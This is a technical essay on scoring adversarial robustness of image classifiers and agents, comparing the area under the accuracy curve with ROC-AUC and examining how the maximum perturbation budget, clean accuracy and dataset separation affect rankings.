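| Prepared on another network | Conditional | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Prepared on another network | Unconditional | 65.7% | 66.1% |

Separation-aware training moves ahead because its clean accuracy is more than one percentage point higher. The differences in overall score are all under one point, and Cairns and colleagues trained each version only three times. The swap shows that counting clean accuracy can change the order of closely matched methods, but it is poor evidence that either method is better.

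The name of a score doesn't always reveal how it treats clean performance. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents that control simulated robots from camera images and plan with a learned model of their surroundings. An agent has no accuracy, so they plotted its task score against the budget and took the area under that curve. They call the result "clean-normalized", but the formula divides by a constant that is the same for every agent:

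nAUC = area/((ε_K − ε₀) × C),

where ε₀ and ε_K are the lowest and highest budgets. The constant C is 1,000 for the DeepMind Control Suite, whose tasks include balancing and walking, and 1 for MetaWorld, whose tasks involve moving objects with a robot arm. Both values are the top of the benchmark's scale. An agent's score without an attack therefore counts in full, as clean accuracy does in the AUAC. The agent Dreamer-Pro averaged 859 points on the Control Suite before any attack, so its nAUC there could not exceed 0.859 unless an attack improved its performance.

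The agent R2-Dreamer had the highest average nAUC across five kinds of attack and random noise on both benchmarks, with 0.452 on the Control Suite and 0.612 on MetaWorld. It would still lead if each agent's average were divided by its own average score without an attack. On the Control Suite, R2-Dreamer would then have 0.487 and Dreamer-InfoNCE 0.449. The original Dreamer scored higher than R2-Dreamer without an attack, so the division would put it further behind.

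### When the choice reverses the order

The winner would have been the same in all of these studies, but a case where it changes is easy to construct. Suppose model J's accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% without a perturbation to 10% at 16/255, and model K's falls from 60% to 30% over the same range. The table compares them with the constant classifier on ten equally common classes. For the ARA, each line continues at its own slope until it reaches 10%.

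| Measure | J | K | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| AUAC up to 16/255 | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| AUAC divided by clean accuracy | 55.6% | 75% | 100% |
| ARA | 6.4/255 | 6.7/255 | 0 |

J has the higher AUAC. Dividing each area by clean accuracy makes K's score higher, because K keeps half of its clean accuracy at a budget of 16/255 and J keeps only a ninth. K also has a slightly larger ARA, but only because the ARA has no maximum budget. If the area above chance stopped at 16/255, J's would be larger, at 6.4/255 compared with 5.6/255 for K.

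The plain AUAC is the more relevant score for someone choosing which of the two models to deploy. A wrong answer does as much harm if the model would have made the mistake anyway as it does if an attacker caused it. Most systems also receive far more ordinary inputs than attacks, and the AUAC gives no weight to a budget of exactly zero. If only one picture in a hundred were under attack, J would be right about 90% of the time and K about 60%, a much larger difference than the one between their AUACs.

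The case for dividing by clean accuracy is strongest when researchers want to know what makes a model fragile. Kunhardt and colleagues asked whether fragility differs between digits and objects, and a score that included the difficulty of the task would have obscured the answer. Work on accidental image damage uses the same reasoning. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, divides accuracy on noisy images by accuracy on clean ones, arguing that the ratio allows comparison across models and datasets. *CHAOS* (2025), which tests models that read charts, argues that equal drops are not equivalent when models start from different accuracies. A fall from 90% to 60% leaves two thirds of the original accuracy, while a fall from 50% to 20% leaves two fifths. The *CHAOS* score combines the relative and absolute declines.

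Relative scores judge each model on a different set of inputs, which is a flaw that matters even in research on causes. In the five-picture example, suppose the model gets worse and misclassifies the second picture without any attack. Its AUAC up to 16/255 falls from 42.5% to 40%, as it should. But its R rises from 53.1% to 66.7%, because the most fragile of the correctly classified pictures no longer counts. A model that has learned only the easy pictures can look robust for the same reason. Comparing two models only on pictures that both classify correctly would remove this advantage, but it would not measure robustness on the other pictures.

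Bunzel avoids the choice by reporting clean and robust accuracy side by side, arguing that the trade-off between them has two dimensions and doesn't belong in one number. The same approach works for areas under the curve: if a paper reports clean accuracy with either the AUAC or R, readers can calculate the other. To calculate ARA, they also need to know the naive baseline and how the curve behaves at large budgets.

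## How far does the comparison with the area under the ROC curve hold?

Bouniot and colleagues modelled the AUAC on ROC-AUC, and each is the probability that one randomly drawn number exceeds another. They differ mainly in where the second number comes from, and this affects which known objections to ROC-AUC also apply to the AUAC.

### An ROC curve from six patients

A binary classifier usually gives each case a score and labels it positive if the score reaches a threshold and negative otherwise. Suppose a classifier scores brain scans from six patients. The three ill patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three healthy ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2.

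The true-positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of ill patients that the program flags. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients that it flags. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these values:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/6 |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 4/6 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/6 |
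| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| 0.4 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 0.3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 4/6 |
| 0.2 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/6 |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It rises by a third each time the threshold passes an ill patient's score and moves right by a third each time the threshold passes a healthy patient's. The area under it consists of three strips, each a third wide, with heights of 1/3, 1 and 1, so the total is 7/9, or 0.778.

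Each strip corresponds to one healthy patient, and its height is the share of ill patients who score higher than that patient. The area is therefore the share of ill–healthy pairs in which the ill patient scores higher. One ill patient outscores the healthy patient who scored 0.8, and all three ill patients outscore the other two healthy patients, so the ill patient scores higher in seven of the nine pairs. The same argument works for any number of cases if a tie counts as half, so ROC-AUC is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative.

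Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this result to radiologists. In their example, one reader rated CT images from 58 normal and 51 abnormal patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,487 of the 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal image, and the ratings were equal in 310. Counting each tie as half gives 0.893, which is exactly the area under the curve when straight lines join its points. Hanley and McNeil stressed that the result doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or any other distribution.

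Bouniot and colleagues wrote that ROC-AUC takes into account "both accuracy and recall". Recall is the vertical axis, but the horizontal axis is the false-positive rate, not accuracy. Unlike these two rates, accuracy depends on how common each class is. At a threshold of 0.4, the program is right about five of the six patients, or 83%. With ten healthy patients for every ill one and the same two rates, its accuracy would be 70%, but the ROC curve and its area would stay the same. This mistake doesn't affect the definition of the AUAC, but the AUAC is an average of accuracy, so it depends on the mix of classes. If cats are easier to attack than lorries, a test set with more cats gives a lower AUAC.

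### The same probability in both areas

ROC-AUC is the probability that X exceeds Y, where X is the score of a random positive and Y is the score of a random negative. The AUAC is also the probability that X exceeds Y, but X is the minimal perturbation of a random test input and Y is a budget drawn uniformly between 0 and ε_max.

Counting pairs therefore works for the AUAC too. In the earlier example, five pictures have minimal perturbations of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 40, in units of 1/255. With eight budgets of 1, 3, 5, ..., 15 in the same units, the pictures withstand 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8 budgets. That is 17 of the 40 pairs of picture and budget, or 42.5%, which is the AUAC up to 16/255.

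The accuracy curve can even be redrawn as an ROC curve. If the minimal perturbations are the positives' scores and the budgets are the negatives' scores, then at a threshold t

true-positive rate = A(t), and false-positive rate = 1 − t/ε_max.

Plotting one against the other gives the accuracy curve, reversed from left to right and rescaled to a width of 1. The area under this curve is the AUAC.

Both measures also average over many operating points instead of using just one. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) points out that ROC-AUC is the average sensitivity when every value of specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) is equally likely. The AUAC similarly weights every budget up to ε_max equally.

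For an ROC curve, however, both sets of scores come from the test data, whereas for the AUAC only the minimal perturbations do. The evaluator sets the budgets by choosing a range and spacing them evenly over it.

### The user sets the threshold, but the attacker sets the budget

A hospital can choose its threshold after looking at the ROC curve, and can change it later. Each point on the curve is a possible compromise between missed illnesses and false alarms, and the hospital can ignore the points it doesn't like.

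The defender has no such choice on the accuracy curve. A defender would always prefer a budget of zero, but the attacker decides how much to change the input. Since accuracy never rises with the budget, an attacker who can use any budget up to ε_max gains nothing by using a smaller one. The smaller budgets in the average matter only if some attackers face tighter limits, for example to avoid notice.

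This difference matters when two curves cross. If two scan-reading programs have crossing ROC curves, a hospital can use the program that does better at the false-positive rate the hospital has chosen. A developer comparing two defended models with crossing accuracy curves usually has to choose one without knowing which budget an attacker will use.

### Upper limits and reference values

Neither rate on an ROC plot can exceed 100%, so the full area needs no choice of upper limit. The budget axis of an accuracy curve has no equally useful endpoint. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so whoever computes the area has to choose a smaller maximum budget.

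ROC-AUC also has a fixed reference value of 0.5. Random scoring gives this value on average for any dataset, because a random positive is as likely to score below a random negative as above it. A value well below 0.5 still reflects useful information, since reversing the ranking turns an area of 0.2 into 0.8.

The AUAC of a classifier that always gives the same answer depends on how common that class is, so an AUAC of 50% doesn't indicate chance performance as a ROC-AUC of 0.5 does. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier scores only 10%. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested fraud detectors on several datasets, including one of credit-card payments in which only 0.17% are fraudulent. On that dataset, a program that approved every payment would have an AUAC of 99.83% at any maximum budget, but a ROC-AUC of 0.5, because every payment would get the same score. Zeng and colleagues avoided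 accuracy as their main measure because of this imbalance.

### Changing the scale

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring the six patients' scores gives 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16 for the ill patients and 0.64, 0.09 and 0.04 for the healthy ones. The order is the same, so the area is still 7/9.

This lets us compare programs that score on different scales, but it also hides some errors. Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008), in *AUC*, review the use of ROC-AUC for models that predict where a species lives, and point out that a model could overestimate every probability and still have a high ROC-AUC. An accurate model can also have a low ROC-AUC. If a species occupies 40% of the sites in one half of a region and 60% in the other half, a model that predicts exactly those probabilities has an ROC-AUC of only 0.6.

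The AUAC changes when the budget scale is stretched unevenly. The table uses the imaginary classifiers P and Q from earlier. P is 50% accurate at every budget up to 16/255, while Q is 100% accurate below 8/255 and 0% accurate from there on. Each row gives their average accuracy when the budgets are spaced evenly on a different scale. The logarithmic scale must start above zero, so the table includes an ordinary scale with the same starting point for comparison.

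| Scale on which budgets are evenly spread | Range (in 1/255) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0 to 16 | 50% | 50% |
| Square of the budget | 0 to 16 | 50% | 25% |
| Budget | 1 to 16 | 50% | 46.7% |
| Logarithm of the budget | 1 to 16 | 50% | 75% |

Between 1/255 and 16/255, P has the higher average on the ordinary scale, but Q has a large lead on the logarithmic one. Both rows use the same classifiers and minimal perturbations. A logarithmic scale gives each doubling of the budget the same weight, so the budgets from 1/255 to 2/255 count as much as those from 8/255 to 16/255. Three of the four doublings lie below 8/255, where Q is always right.

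Squaring the patients' scores applied the same transformation to the positives and the negatives, so no pair changed order. Applying the same transformation to the minimal perturbations and a fixed set of budgets would also leave the AUAC unchanged. The AUAC changes here because the evaluator chooses new budgets, evenly spaced on the new scale, instead of transforming the old ones.

Changing units has no effect. Writing 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale as 0.031 on the 0–1 scale multiplies every minimal perturbation and ε_max by the same factor, so the factor cancels. But using the squared perturbation size or a logarithmic scale changes the weighting. Weighting sizes evenly on a linear scale is a convention, and the test data give no reason to prefer it.

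### Crossing curves and irrelevant settings

When two ROC curves cross, the classifier with the larger area may be worse over almost the entire range that its users need. Hand expects crossings to be common, because developers tend to compare classifiers that differ by small improvements. Hand cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared various classifiers on ten datasets. A single classifier had the best curve throughout on only one of them.

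This objection also applies to the AUAC. Of the two SAT networks on CIFAR-100 whose accuracy curves crossed, the one with the smaller AUAC was the better choice against an attacker limited to changes below about 5/255.

Lobo and colleagues also object that ROC-AUC includes thresholds that almost nobody would use, such as those that flag nearly every case or nearly none. The AUAC can include irrelevant budgets in the same way. If the only realistic attacks stay within 4/255, three quarters of the weight in an AUAC up to 16/255 falls on irrelevant budgets. Lowering ε_max excludes irrelevant large budgets, but not irrelevant small ones.

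Lobo and colleagues also object that ROC-AUC gives missed positives and false alarms equal weight, even if one does far more harm than the other. The AUAC likewise gives all wrong labels equal weight, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as confusing a stop sign with a speed limit sign. Another of their objections is that ROC-AUC doesn't show which cases the errors affect. The AUAC doesn't either, and Lobo and colleagues note that every single-number measure of accuracy shares this weakness.

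Their main objection concerns the area of land that a study covers. Enlarging it usually adds places where the species obviously cannot live. Even a poor model gives these places low scores, so its ROC-AUC rises. Similarly, suppose three more healthy patients, each with a score of 0.1, are added to the six patients. Every ill patient scores higher than all three, so the share of correctly ordered pairs rises from 7 of 9 to 16 of 18, or 0.889, although the program is no better at separating the original six.

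Raising ε_max usually lowers the AUAC, because it adds high values of Y and X then exceeds Y less often. Adding easy negatives has the opposite effect on the ROC-AUC, because the added values of Y are low. The ROC-AUC needs no upper limit, but it still depends on which negatives are included, and that choice is easier to overlook than a stated maximum budget.

### The AUAC is closer to a partial ROC area

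When only some false-positive rates are acceptable, researchers can measure the area over only those rates. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, showed how to calculate and compare areas over a range of false-positive rates chosen in advance. *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* uses such an area to judge rankings of gene pairs, because laboratories can follow up only the first few candidates. The paper takes the area over false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1 and divides it by 0.1.

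The AUAC has the same structure, with ε_max in place of the highest false-positive rate. Up to a false-positive rate of 1/3, the six-patient curve has an area of 1/9 and therefore an average height of 1/3, which is also the share of ill patients who score higher than every healthy patient.

Restricting the range removes the fixed reference value of 0.5. Random scores have an average height of 0.05 over false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1, and of 0.17 over rates from 0 to 1/3. McClish proposed a correction, and *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives its formula for a range from 0 to β:

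standardised area = ½ × (1 + (area − β²/2)/(β − β²/2)).

Here β²/2 is the area for random scores and β is the area for perfect ones. The standardised value is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect scores, whatever the range. For the six patients, with false-positive rates up to 1/3, it is 0.6. The *roc_auc_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn returns this value when a user sets a maximum false-positive rate.

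A similar correction for the AUAC would need an agreed score for a useless model. One candidate is the accuracy of a model that always gives the same answer, but an undefended network can score lower than that under attack, so it would not be the lowest possible score.

Averaging over a range can also hide a difference that is clear at one point. McClish compared ROC curves for head CT scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, the curves differed significantly at a false-positive rate of 10%, but their areas between 0 and 10% did not. Similarly, two models can differ clearly at 8/255 and have almost the same AUAC.

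### Hand's objection about the costs of errors

Hand considered crossing curves a lesser problem than the way ROC-AUC weights the harm done by different errors. Missing an ill patient and alarming a healthy one usually do different amounts of harm. If a hospital knows the ratio of the two harms, it can find the threshold that does the least total harm. If it doesn't, it can calculate the least total harm for each plausible ratio and average the results, giving more weight to the more likely ratios.

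Hand proved that ROC-AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind. If π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two classes, the average cost is

L = 2π₀π₁(1 − AUC).

The formula holds only for one set of weights, which comes from the classifier's own scores. ROC-AUC weights each threshold by how many cases score there, and each threshold is best for a particular cost ratio.

For example, suppose a program's scores are accurate probabilities, so that 60% of the patients with a score of 0.6 are ill. A threshold of 0.6 is best when a false alarm does one and a half times as much harm as a missed illness. If all the scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6, ROC-AUC covers only ratios of these harms between 2:3 and 3:2. If another program's scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, it covers ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. But the harm done by a missed illness depends on the disease and its treatment, not on which program the hospital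 uses. Hand likens comparing programs by ROC-AUC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The default weights follow a symmetrical curve that is higher for roughly equal costs than for extreme ratios. Hand acknowledges this default is somewhat arbitrary, and recommends also reporting the measure with different weights when researchers know more about the costs.

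Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's conclusion depends on users always choosing the best threshold. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold for one set of data may not be the best for the next. Flach and colleagues instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case and treated all cost proportions as equally likely. For two equally common classes and a large sample, the expected cost is then

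(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

A higher ROC-AUC always means a lower expected cost, and the weighting of costs is the same for every classifier.

The six patients show what this average contains. The mean accuracy over the seven thresholds in the earlier table is 61.9%, so the mean error is 38.1%. The small-sample version of the formula gives the same error:

(6/7) × (1 − 7/9)/2 + (8/7) × 1/4 = 0.381.

ROC-AUC is therefore a rescaled average of accuracy over thresholds if both classes have equal weight. It thus resembles the AUAC more closely than the 2021 paper's brief explanation suggested.

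Flach and colleagues don't fully answer Hand's criticism. Under their assumptions, even a classifier that ranks every ill patient above every healthy one has an expected cost of 1/4, because many randomly chosen thresholds are poor. Their interpretation suits comparisons in which nobody knows how users will set the threshold. Hand's criticism still applies when a hospital will adjust the threshold to its own costs. Neither side disputes that ROC-AUC is a sound measure of how well a classifier ranks cases.

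### Why the maximum budget must be shared

Hand's objection doesn't apply to AUACs computed with the same ε_max. If ε_max is 16/255, the budgets between 3/255 and 4/255 have one sixteenth of the weight for every model, whatever its minimal perturbations are. In this respect the AUAC is more like the H measure than like ROC-AUC, because its weights are chosen by convention but are the same for every model.

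The objection does apply if each model has its own maximum budget. Suppose one model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to zero at 8/255, and another's does so at 24/255. If an evaluator ends each curve where it reaches zero and divides the area by that budget, both models get an AUAC of 50%. With a shared ε_max of 16/255, the first model scores 25% and the second 66.7%. Separate limits hide the difference because each score is relative to that model's own range, much like measurements made with Hand's different rulers.

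Using each model's training budget as its limit would cause the same problem, because each model's area would still be divided by a different length. Scionis and colleagues do not divide their areas by a budget range, so an extra 1/255 of robustness counts equally for every model, even if some curves reach zero much earlier than others.

### ROC-AUC measured under attack

Papers on adversarial robustness also report ordinary ROC-AUCs, which are easy to confuse with the AUAC. Many come from research on detectors, which are meant to recognise attacked inputs and reject them. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on unusual changes between a network's layers. It gives each picture a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold.

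The detector had an ROC-AUC of 99.85% against the one-step fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). This means an attacked picture almost always gets a higher suspicion score than an unperturbed one. The budget is fixed and only the detector's threshold varies, so the figure doesn't show how performance changes with the budget. It also doesn't show how many pictures the network labels correctly.

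The attacker in that test didn't know about the detector. Yun and colleagues also ran attacks designed to both fool the network and evade the detector. For these they reported the robust accuracy of the whole system, where an attack succeeds only if the network mislabels the picture and the detector fails to flag it. They included only pictures that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. The table compares their detector with an earlier one, BEYOND, under the Orthogonal-PGD attack.

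| Budget (ℓ∞) | False-positive rate | Yun and colleagues | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (about 2.6/255) | 5% | 75.40% | 88.38% |
| 0.01 (about 2.6/255) | 50% | 99.58% | 98.81% |
| 8/255 | 5% | 33.70% | 13.80% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 80.77% | 48.20% |

A system with a detector has two settings, the budget and the threshold. An ROC-AUC averages over thresholds at one budget, whereas an AUAC would average robust accuracy over budgets at one false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 5%, BEYOND does better at the smaller budget but Yun and colleagues' detector does better at the larger one, so their accuracy curves must cross in between. The figures are much higher at a false-positive rate of 50%, but the detector rejects half of all unperturbed pictures at that rate.

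An even stronger attack, which directly lowered the suspicion score while fooling the network, reduced the system's robust accuracy to between 20.72% and 23.39% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%. The near-perfect ROC-AUC against an attacker unaware of the defence was therefore a poor predictor of the system's performance against an attacker who knew about it.

A classifier's own ranking can also be measured under attack. Zeng and colleagues did this for fraud detectors, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare classes better than accuracy does. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. They attacked an undefended neural network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, measured on rescaled features such as the payment amount. On a dataset of simulated card payments, the area fell from 0.626 to 0.005. Random scores would give about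 0.006, the share of fraudulent payments in that dataset, so the attack left the network no better than guessing.

The ROC-AUC and the precision-recall area are each measured at a single budget. Measuring either one at many budgets would give a new curve, with that area on the vertical axis and the budget on the horizontal axis. The area under this new curve would be an average over budgets, like the AUAC, but it would measure how well a model ranks cases instead of how often it labels them correctly.

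## How large should the maximum budget be?

In several of Bouniot and colleagues' comparisons, the model with the higher AUAC up to 16/255 has the lower one up to 30/255.

### How the score changes with the limit

Let AUAC(m) be the area up to a maximum budget m, and A(m) the accuracy at that budget. Differentiating the definition gives

dAUAC/dm = (A(m) − AUAC(m))/m.

Accuracy never rises with the budget, so accuracy at the end of the range cannot exceed the average over the range, which is the AUAC. Raising the maximum budget therefore lowers the AUAC, or leaves it unchanged if accuracy is constant over the whole range.

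In the five-picture example, the accuracy at 16/255 is 20% and the AUAC up to that limit is 42.5%. Raising the limit by 1/255 lowers the AUAC by about (42.5 − 20)/16 = 1.4 percentage points. With a limit of 30/255, the AUAC is 32%, and the same increase lowers it by only 0.4 points.

When ε_max is very small, the AUAC is almost the same as clean accuracy. Once ε_max exceeds every model's largest minimal perturbation, the models rank by mean minimal perturbation, and doubling ε_max halves every score without changing the order. The choice of ε_max therefore determines how closely the ranking follows clean accuracy or mean minimal perturbation.

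### What two published areas reveal

If a paper gives the AUAC up to two limits, m₁ and m₂, readers can work out the mean accuracy between them:

mean accuracy from m₁ to m₂ = (m₂ × AUAC(m₂) − m₁ × AUAC(m₁))/(m₂ − m₁).

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, SAT had an AUAC of 51.93% up to 16/255 and 35.12% up to 30/255. Its mean accuracy between the two limits was therefore (30 × 35.12 − 16 × 51.93)/14, or about 15.9%. Madry training had AUACs of 49.37% and 31.54%, which give a mean of about 11.2% between the limits. SAT's lead was 2.6 points up to 16/255 and 4.7 points from 16/255 to 30/255.

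For the undefended network, the two products are 140.7 and 140.8, which differ only because of rounding. The network had no measurable accuracy above 16/255, so its AUAC fell from 8.8% to 4.69% only because the range became longer.

### When the limit changes the winner

A model with a lower AUAC than another at a maximum budget of 16/255 can have a higher one at 30/255 if it is accurate enough at the budgets in between. The range up to 16/255 is 16 units long and the rest is 14, so to catch up, the model needs a mean accuracy beyond 16/255 that is 16/14, or about 1.14, points higher than the other model's for each point of AUAC by which it trailed at 16/255.

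The table lists six such reversals from the results of Bouniot and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and the last column follows from the formula above. The first row uses the small ResNet-20 network and PGD. The others use the larger WideResNet and the trust-region attack, which is a minimum-norm attack. In the last three rows, the same method used a training budget of 4/255 or 8/255.

| Models compared | AUAC up to 16/255 | AUAC up to 30/255 | Mean accuracy from 16/255 to 30/255 |
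|---|---|---|---|
| SAT with σ = 10 and σ = 1, CIFAR-10 | 44.69 and 44.26 | 28.09 and 29.69 | 9.1 and 13.0 |
| Mixed and Madry, CIFAR-10 | 52.22 and 52.05 | 34.89 and 36.07 | 15.1 and 17.8 |
| Mixed and SAT, CIFAR-100 | 27.95 and 27.80 | 16.71 and 19.27 | 3.9 and 9.5 |
| Madry trained at 4/255 and 8/255, CIFAR-10 | 52.56 and 52.05 | 34.93 and 36.07 | 14.8 and 17.8 |
| ATDA trained at 4/255 and 8/255, CIFAR-100 | 30.82 and 30.15 | 19.40 and 19.64 | 6.3 and 7.6 |
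| SAT trained at 4/255 and 8/255, CIFAR-100 | 29.71 and 27.80 | 18.99 and 19.27 | 6.7 and 9.5 |

Some of the leads in area up to 16/255 are so small that a slightly higher limit would remove them. If each pair's gap were constant from 16/255 to 30/255, the areas for Mixed and Madry training would tie at a limit of about 17/255, and those for the two versions of SAT in the first row would tie just below 18/255.

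Bouniot and colleagues fixed σ at 1 for all their later experiments because it gave the most robust defence overall. On CIFAR-10, σ = 1 is the most robust only over the longer range of budgets. Over budgets up to 16/255, it ranks third of the five values they tried, behind 10 and 100.

The limit also matters for their idea of choosing a training budget by AUAC. They tested four methods on two datasets, and in five of these eight cases the larger training budget gives the higher AUAC at both limits. In the other three, the smaller budget gives the higher AUAC up to 16/255, and the larger one does up to 30/255. A developer who used the AUAC this way would first have to decide how large an attack matters, which is much the same decision as choosing the training budget.

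### Can people still see and recognise the pictures?

Bouniot and colleagues chose limits of 16/255, where they judged that perturbations become visible, and 30/255, beyond which they judged that a person could no longer recognise the class. They illustrated both with sample CIFAR-10 pictures and used the same limits for CIFAR-100. Other researchers have tested or discussed similar thresholds.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, asked people to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice a difference from the original picture. They used three 299-by-299-pixel photographs and analysed the answers of 42 attentive participants. On a photograph of a cat, the median participant noticed a change to a 96-pixel rectangle when it reached 35/255, but noticed a change to a square of about 10,000 pixels at only 12/255. So even for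 one photograph, no single ℓ∞ budget separates visible from invisible changes.

Adversarial perturbations were easier to see. People noticed the changes that the fast gradient sign method made to a photograph of a panda when those changes totaled about 1.07 million across all 268,203 values, or roughly 4/255 per value, far below 16/255. However, the participants could go back and compare each picture with the original, and their photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10 pictures.

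In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) sorted budgets for CIFAR-10 itself by looking at examples. They call perturbations of 8/255 imperceptible. At 16/255, some pictures look unchanged and others look partly like another class. At 32/255, the changes are obvious and often alter the class, so they consider robustness at that budget to be of no practical relevance. This broadly supports the two limits of the 2021 paper, but it too is a judgement from sample pictures.

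*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested recognition directly by asking 99 people to assign CIFAR-10 pictures to one of the ten classes. The attacks had an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 (25.5/255) and targeted an adversarially trained network.

| Pictures shown | Average human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 91% |
| Attacked, with the picture kept as similar as possible | 79% |
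| Attacked, with the picture made less similar | 36% |

At this size, people could still recognise most pictures under one attack but only about a third under another, so the claim that people recognise the class up to 30/255 holds only for some perturbations. Robust accuracy counts the worst perturbation within the budget, so we cannot ignore those that make pictures unrecognisable to people.

Even a maximum budget of 8/255 may be too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking under ℓ∞. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the perturbed versions of those pictures. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label,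 or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

If people labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The result comes from three labellers on the team that built the network, so it is weak support for an exact figure, but it conflicts with the view that 8/255 is always imperceptible. The network under attack may explain part of the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks fool people more easily when the target network is robust. If so, a budget that doesn't change the class people see in tests of weak models may change it in tests of robust ones, and the sensible limit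 would fall as defences improve.

### The limit set by the data

The distances between test inputs also limit what any classifier can achieve. Suppose two inputs from different classes are a distance D apart. The point halfway between them is D/2 from each, so an attacker with a budget of D/2 can turn either input into that point. The classifier gives that point one label, which is wrong for at least one of the inputs, so no classifier can be robustly correct on both at a budget of D/2 or more.

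Two groups have measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between classes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) used 10,000 images from each dataset below and removed duplicates. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared each training image with its nearest neighbour from another class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

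| Dataset | Smallest distance, Risse | Half of it | Smallest distance, Yang | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112/255 | 0.737 | 94/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34/255 | 0.212 | 27/255 |
| SVHN | not measured | not measured | 0.094 | 12/255 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9/255 | not measured | not measured |

For CIFAR-10, a maximum budget of 30/255 is below half the smallest distance found in one study and above half the smallest distance found in the other. The studies probably differ because the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 pictures, and the closest pair in a larger collection is usually closer. Yang and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.220 between test and training pictures, half of which is 28/255. Strictly, only distances between two test pictures limit an AUAC, because errors on training pictures don't affect the score.

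For the traffic signs, even 16/255 is well above the half-distance of 9/255. The same limit therefore has a different meaning on each dataset.

Risse and colleagues discuss the full distance between two inputs with different labels, instead of half of it. They write that at budgets of about 0.25 or more on CIFAR-10, an attacker can turn pictures of one class into pictures of another, so any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness. The full distance, D, matters for a different reason. A classifier that is robust on one input at a budget of D must give the other input the same label, so it gets the other input wrong even without an attack.

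Yang and colleagues call a dataset r-separated if its classes are at least 2r apart, and report that the full separation is three to seven times the usual budget. The factor of two is easy to overlook. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) gives the same ratio for r, which doubles the apparent margin.

If ε_max is larger than D, the AUAC can even be higher for a classifier that makes an unnecessary mistake. The closest pair of traffic signs, for example, are about 17.9/255 apart. If a classifier labels both correctly, their minimal perturbations add up to at most 17.9/255, because no point on the line between them can have both labels. Another classifier might give every picture in the neighbourhood the label of the first sign. It would get the second sign wrong even without an attack, but no attack within the range of budgets could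 change the label it gives the first.

| Maximum budget | Best average score for the pair if both signs are correct without an attack | Score if one is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 56% | 50% |
| 30/255 | 30% | 50% |

Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier which assigns each input to the nearest class can be perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of up to half the separation between the classes. Their proof assumes that one knows where the classes lie, so it doesn't show that training on a limited number of examples will find such a classifier. Current networks fall far short of this performance.

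The smallest distance is also an unreliable basis for a limit because it depends on a single pair. SVHN includes one picture twice with different labels, so its smallest distance is zero until someone removes the duplicate. And a budget that exceeds half the distance between just one pair among 10,000 test pictures lowers the achievable accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

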